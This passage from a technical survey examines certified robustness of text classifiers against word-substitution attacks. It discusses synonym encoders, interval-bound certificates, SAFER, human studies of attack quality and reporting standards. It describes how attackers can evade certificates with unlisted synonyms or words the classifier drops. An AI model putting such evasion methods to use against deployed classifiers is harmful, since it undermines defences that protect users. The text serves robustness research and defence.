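They tested the method only on typing errors and say that it extends easily to synonyms. The definitions do apply to synonyms, which are simpler in one respect: every replacement is a vocabulary word with its own code, whereas most typing errors produce strings outside the vocabulary. But accuracy may be lower with synonyms. Giving each connected group a single code worked almost as well as the tuned encoder for typing errors, but with the neighbour lists of Jia and colleagues it would merge "good" with "bad".

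The fidelity measure is also less suitable for synonyms. If "great" and "bad" are equally common, it penalizes merging "good" with either word equally, although only merging it with "bad" harms a sentiment classifier. Jones and colleagues note that ordinary word vectors could replace the 0-and-1 vectors, which would make the penalty larger for "bad" than for "great" if antonyms' vectors lie far apart. The harm from a merger also depends on the task. A topic classifier may lose little accuracy if "good" and "bad" share a code, so an encoder that serves several tasks has to keep distinctions that matter for only some of them.

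The guarantee covers only the edits the encoder was built to handle. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that an attack on a classifier with robust encodings succeeded 0.96% of the time under the original limits on typing errors, and 98.09% of the time when one of those limits was removed. A synonym encoder has the same weakness, because a replacement from outside its lists may have a different code from the original word.

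### Distances in place of codes

Fast Triplet Metric Learning, the method of Yang and colleagues, moves the vectors of synonyms together without making them identical, so a word with two meanings can stay near both of its groups. After training, the average distance from "substantial" to one group of its synonyms was 0.0004, compared with 3.85 to the other group and 6.69 to an unrelated group. The word was practically identical to the first group but more than half as far from the second as from the unrelated one. The method therefore still favors one group, though less strictly than SEM, which puts each word in only one.

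Chains of synonyms cause the same difficulty here. The distance between the two ends of a chain can't exceed the total length of its links, so if "good" and "bad" are to stay 6 apart on a chain of ten links, at least one pair of supposed synonyms must be at least 0.6 apart. Clean accuracy was lowest when Yang and colleagues trained only for closeness between synonyms, without pushing other words away.

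Like an encoder, the trained vectors can be reused with more than one network. Yang and colleagues took vectors trained with a convolutional network, froze them and trained an LSTM on top in the ordinary way. On IMDB, the LSTM had 87.9% clean accuracy and at least 80.2% under each of four attacks. With frozen GloVe vectors instead, clean accuracy was 89.4%, but accuracy under attack was as low as 1.4%. BERT first needed whole words added to its vocabulary, which grew from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Adding fewer words reduced its accuracy under the PWWS attack, from 81.2% to 64.7% with the fewest added words.

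A shared code gives a certificate without bounds on the network, but vectors that are merely close do not, because a small difference in input can still change the network's output a lot.

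## What a certificate promises under a given substitution set

Whether it rests on interval bounds, shared codes or random votes, a certificate proves that a classifier gives one label to every text in a stated perturbation space. People who rely on the classifier want to know something else, namely that nobody can get a wrong answer out of it by rewording a text. That conclusion is useful and justified only if three further statements are true:

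- Every text in the perturbation space has the same correct label as the original.
- Every rewording that an attacker would send, and that keeps the correct label, is in the perturbation space.
- The certified classifier is the one in use, including everything that happens to a text before it reaches the network.

Verifiers don't check whether the substitution list includes every word an attacker might use, or whether each replacement preserves the correct label. If an attacker uses an unlisted word, the certificate doesn't apply to the altered text. A listed replacement that changes the correct label does more harm, because the certificate still applies and guarantees that the classifier keeps the original label, which is now wrong.

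### Replacements that change the label

One of the failures Huang and colleagues found was on an SST sentence saying that a film has a nice concept "but fails loudly in execution". Their network labelled it negative, but positive when "aloud" replaced "loudly". The substitution list includes this pair even though the words differ in meaning. To fail loudly is to fail conspicuously, and it is hard to say what failing aloud would be. The altered sentence is still a complaint because it still says the film fails, so it is reasonable to require the same label.

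Other replacements come closer to changing the verdict. In the attacked reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "the worst writing" becomes "the toughest writing", and a subplot that "marred" a film now "tempered" it. A long review usually contains enough other evidence to survive this. A single sentence may not. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, print one-sentence reviews altered by TextFooler, in which "hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable" and a "riveting" film becomes a "baffling" one. A classifier that changes its label here may be reading correctly. (TextFooler accepts more distant neighbours than the lists used for certification, so not all of these pairs would be on such a list.)

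Some substitutions change the meaning only slightly. Wang and colleagues open their paper on *CluCERT* with an airline whose response to delays was "thoughtful", and treat "polite" as a near-synonym that shouldn't change the label, though "polite" is weaker praise. Several such changes can add up, and the perturbation space contains every combination of them, so it isn't enough for each substitution to be harmless alone.

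In textual entailment, substitutions can change the correct label systematically. Making the hypothesis more general usually preserves entailment, but making it more specific, such as by replacing "dogs" with "puppies", can break it. The safe direction is reversed for contradiction, because a caption that rules out dogs also rules out puppies but may not rule out animals. Neither direction is safe for a neutral pair. A good substitution list would therefore depend on the correct label, which is unknown for a new pair, and lists of nearest neighbours ignore direction.

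Alzantot and colleagues fooled their model by replacing "runner" with "racer", which arguably changes the correct label. Someone who strives for a finish line is probably racing, so most readers would still choose entailment, but "neutral" would be defensible. The model's answer, contradiction, is wrong either way. Huang and colleagues mention that their method could also cover attacks based on lexical entailment. A verifier would then need to know the correct label after each replacement, instead of always requiring the original one.

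Replacements that change the correct label also limit the robust accuracy that a classifier should reach. If 10% of the test texts have a variant with a different correct label, a classifier that labels every text and variant correctly has a robust accuracy of 90%. A certified accuracy above 90% would mean that the classifier gives some of these variants the original text's label despite the change in meaning.

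### How readers judge the substitutions

Alzantot and colleagues asked their 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of the attacked reviews and also to compare 100 reviews with their attacked versions, rating each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, although the middle of the scale is 2.5.

Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity makes attacks look better than they are, because two texts that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked crowd workers whether the changes preserve the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and collected ten answers on each. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged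 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that they propose. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

An automatic grammar checker also found more errors after the attack than before in half of the texts TextFooler altered, one of which described a film as "a grates, lanky flick". When workers judged whether one-sentence reviews were real or altered by a computer, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

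Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that readers would accept. They showed workers pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine of 0.9 between counter-fitted vectors, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how these limits affected TextFooler's attacks on BERT. MR is a set of one-sentence film reviews, and MNLI is a second entailment dataset.

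| Dataset | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word distance accounts for most of the drop. With only the other two conditions in place, attacks succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts. The search method made much less difference. On MR, replacing TextFooler's search with the genetic one raised success from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original limits and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones.

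An undefended BERT resists most attacks that use only substitutions readers accept. Much of the fragility that certified training removes may involve replacements that shouldn't count as synonyms. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no acceptable substitution would change the prediction, and an attack that succeeds on one review in seven still matters.

A certificate for a sentiment classifier requires only that substitutions preserve the label, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) measured directly whether the label was preserved. Forty-three crowd workers tried to fool RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 170 IMDB reviews. They could replace any word with any other, saw the model's response after each attempt, and were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact.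 Four automatic attacks ran on the same reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of every altered text.

| Attacker | Changed the model's label | Of these, kept the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% |
| BAE (candidates from BERT) | 43.0% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% |

TextFooler's changes kept the sentiment of 93% of the reviews, although other judges had doubted that they keep the meaning. Both results are plausible for long reviews, which can lose a good deal of their meaning and still be clearly for or against a film. The 93% is close to the 92.3% that Alzantot and colleagues found for individual answers.

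*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports lower figures. Its annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of original test examples and 71% of the altered examples its search constructed. These studies mostly used texts that an attack had selected because they fool a model, so they provide little evidence about the average variant. They still matter for certificates, which must also cover the worst variants.

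Lists from a masked language model do worse. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated 100 word pairs from each of several attacks without context and another 100 in context. The paper concludes that taking a masked model's top 48 or 50 suggestions doesn't work without a further condition on word similarity. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* also found that four widely used substitution methods produce a large fraction of words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

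None of these human judgments concerns entailment, the task on which a small change of wording is most likely to change the label. Alzantot and colleagues tested only sentiment, and Morris and colleagues collected no meaning scores for SNLI or MNLI.

### Synonyms that the set leaves out

Nearly half of the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no listed replacement, so the certificate treats them as fixed. Many are presumably names or rare words, but an attacker with a thesaurus could surely find substitutes for some of them.

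Preprocessing creates another gap in the certificate's coverage because the classifier deletes any word outside its vocabulary. Replacing a common word with a rare synonym therefore has the same effect as deleting it, and a certificate for substitutions doesn't cover deletions. An attacker who knows this doesn't need to search the listed words and can look for synonyms that the classifier will drop.

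A proof can cover so little that it is hardly useful. Casadio and colleagues eventually verified two small regions of their sentence space, after reducing it from 384 to 30 dimensions. One region contained six questions from the dataset, and the other contained three: "who am i chatting with?", the same question with two letters swapped, and the same question without its question mark.

A substitution list can include poor substitutes for some words and omit good ones for others. For example, it can include "toughest" as a substitute for "worst" but have no substitutes for the next word. A list's length is therefore not evidence that it covers the substitutions an attacker would use.

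### Rewording beyond single words

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object to defining robustness by word substitution, whichever substitutions are allowed. A model that is robust around "the movie was good" must give "the film was nice" the same label, but it may label "an enjoyable thriller" differently, even though that phrase has a similar meaning in a different form.

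Semantic robustness has been proposed as an alternative to robustness against word substitution. It is defined by a linguistic rule, such as negation, that turns one text into many and may change the correct label. A model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the new texts is at most a small amount τ below its usual performance.

They tested this with templates, such as a sentence saying that a film is not very boring, which a model should label positive. The networks had about 90% accuracy on SST. On negated sentences, ordinary fully connected networks were right 40% of the time, and those given interval training with two sizes of embedding ball were right 39% and 42% of the time. Interval training improved convolutional networks' accuracy from 38% to 50% and 47%, which is no better than guessing. On sentences with mixed sentiment, it lowered the fully connected networks'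 accuracy from 47% to less than 30%.

These results show that certified training doesn't teach a network to handle negation, though nobody had proved or claimed that it would. Jia and colleagues call robustness to substitution necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. The balls had a radius of at most 0.01 in a space about 3.17 across, so we can infer little from the experiment about networks trained on full synonym lists. Pre-training helped far more than either kind of training, and BERT was right on 79% of the negated sentences with no robust training.

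Semantic robustness also lacks a worst-case guarantee because it is an average over sampled texts. A model can pass while failing on some of them, and an attacker needs only one failure. The critique is best read as limiting what people can infer from a certificate. A guarantee about synonyms is useful when attackers swap words, as long as nobody takes it as a guarantee about paraphrase.

### An attacker with a different list

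A common objection is that defenders can't know which words an attacker will use. Bouri and Saoud raise it against most certified defences. It is partly right, but it asks for more than the defender needs. Let T be the set of replacements that keep the correct label at some position, and A the set available to the attacker. If the attacker uses a word outside T, the text now has a different correct label and a changed prediction may well be right. The defender's set S therefore only has to satisfy

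A ∩ T ⊆ S ⊆ T.

Setting S equal to T would satisfy this for every possible attacker. The defender has to know which replacements readers accept, and that depends on the language and the task. Nobody has a list of these replacements, and the human studies show that readers disagree about which ones belong on it.

T also includes clumsy or ungrammatical replacements that leave the label unchanged, and some attackers don't care about style. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who distribute illegal PDFs, whose readers know the file has been altered and don't mind. Jia and colleagues use a language model to filter out replacements that read badly. This is sensible if the attacker wants to go unnoticed, but otherwise it favors the defender too much. Jia and colleagues trained their networks without the filter, so someone could also certify them without it.

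One can answer the objection by widening the set. A certificate for the union of several lists covers an attacker who uses any one of them or mixes them. But the union also contains every list's bad replacements.

Ye and colleagues suggest a more radical version, which they themselves call naive, for attacks that use words outside the list. It adds the unknown-word marker to every substitution set, so the attacker can blank out any word. Without a limit on the number of changes, the attacker can blank out every word, which turns all texts of a given length into the same string of markers. All certified texts of that length would then need the same label. The idea can work only with such a limit, and even then a short review whose verdict depends on one word shouldn't get a certificate.

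Another reply is to attack a certified model with words from outside the list. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, for example, *SAFER* collapses under TextFooler. *Double Perturbation* notes that BAE is more effective than other attacks against robustly trained models, and attributes this to BAE's freedom to use words outside the counter-fitted synonyms. Such tests can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, and some of the successful attacks will have changed the text's correct label.

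A verifier can do better than an attack here. Interval bounds take milliseconds per review, so a paper could quickly report one trained network's certified accuracy under several synonym lists, including some not used in training. The 2023 work on robustness-aware word vectors took a step in this direction by training on part of each word's synonyms and certifying against all of them.

### The same method under two lists

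Two published figures suggest how much the list may matter. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their own list. Ye and colleagues ran the same method with the list in *SAFER* and certified 79.74%, though the list wasn't the only difference between the two experiments.

| | Jia and colleagues | Rerun by Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements per word | At most 8 | No stated maximum |
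| Limit | Euclidean distance 0.5 | Cosine of at least 0.8 |
| Vectors | Counter-fitted | Counter-fitted, with a further correction |
| Filter by context | Language model | None described |
| Test reviews | 1,000 | 1,250 |

The gap of 5.5 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which reviews were chosen. The score rose even though dropping the maximum and the filter should make the attacker stronger and the score lower.

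The distance limit may explain this. Jia and colleagues took their lists from the genetic attack, whose limit Morris and colleagues give as a cosine of 0.75. For vectors of length 1, that equals a squared distance of 0.5. If the original program measured squared distances, the limit in *SAFER*, which looks looser at face value, is actually stricter, and the lists in *SAFER* may well be shorter.

Retraining could also explain the gap. In the 2023 work on word vectors, the original method and a new run of interval training with the same vocabulary differ by about 8 points, which is more than the difference between the two lists. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much the list alone contributes, though it is good evidence that certified accuracies from different papers can't be compared directly.

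For a fixed network, adding a word to a list can widen the boxes but never narrow them, so certified accuracy cannot rise. With empty lists, every correctly classified text has a certificate, and the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues would have a certified accuracy of 81%, the same as its clean accuracy. If every list contained the whole vocabulary, substitutions could turn any text into any other text of the same length, and hardly anything could be certified. The figure of 74.2% lies between these extremes, and its exact position depends on the lists.

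*SAFER* certifies a classifier that votes. The classifier replaces every word with a random choice from a set of up to K related words, runs an underlying network on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker swaps a word for a listed synonym, the two words' sets still largely overlap, so most of the random texts could have come from either version. For each word, let q be the smallest overlap between its set and any synonym's set, as a share of the set. The largest possible shift in any label's share of the votes, Q, is 1 minus the product of the q values for all the words that may change. The winning label therefore cannot change if it leads the next one by more than 2Q. Because the method estimates the shares from 5,000 random texts, it requires a further lead of about 0.046 with two labels, which keeps the chance of a wrong certificate for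 any one text to at most 1%. With ten replaceable words and q = 0.98 for each, Q is 0.18 and the winning label needs about 71% of the votes.

With the same list for the attacker, this certified 81.16% of reviews for a convolutional network and 87.35% for BERT. The size of the random sets, which belong to the defender, matters as well:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
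| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

If the defender's sets are small, they overlap too little to certify much robustness, and if they are very large, the random texts become hard to classify. A reader who sees only "synonym set" in a results table could easily mistake the defender's sets for the attacker's.

### The classifier in use

*SAFER* certifies the label chosen by a vote over many randomly substituted copies of a text. Running the underlying network once on each text saves computation but provides no guarantee, even though the weights are the same. Using far fewer random copies also weakens the guarantee, because the vote may not return the label that would win with unlimited samples.

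When a classifier preprocesses its input, the certificate may cover only the steps after preprocessing. Wang and colleagues have a language model rank the words of an input by importance and keep a fixed number of them. They then compute the certified number of changes on this shortened text. But an attacker edits the full text, where changing one word may alter the ranking and could therefore change several words in the shortened text. The guarantee would apply to the original input only if the shortening step were proven stable or the attacker could edit only the shortened text.

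### What a report of certified accuracy should state

A percentage can't be interpreted without knowing what it covers. The following facts would let a reader judge it:

- The substitution lists themselves, or a program that reproduces them, with the source of the words, the maximum per word, and the exact distance measure. The uncertainty over squared distances shows why a description in words isn't enough.
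- Any filter by context or part of speech, and whether it applied in training, in testing or both.
- The budget, and which parts of the input the attacker may change. For entailment this means saying whether the premise is fixed.
- The share of words that have at least one replacement, and the typical number of variants per text. A high score means little if most words can't change.
- The treatment of words outside the vocabulary.
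- The results of a human check on whether the listed replacements keep the label for this task, with the question that the judges answered.
- The complete classifier that the proof describes, including preprocessing and any random sampling. For a statistical certificate, the number of samples and the error rate per text belong here too.
- Clean accuracy and certified accuracy as shares of the same test texts, with the number of texts and how the researchers chose them.
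- Certified accuracy for the same trained network under at least one other list.
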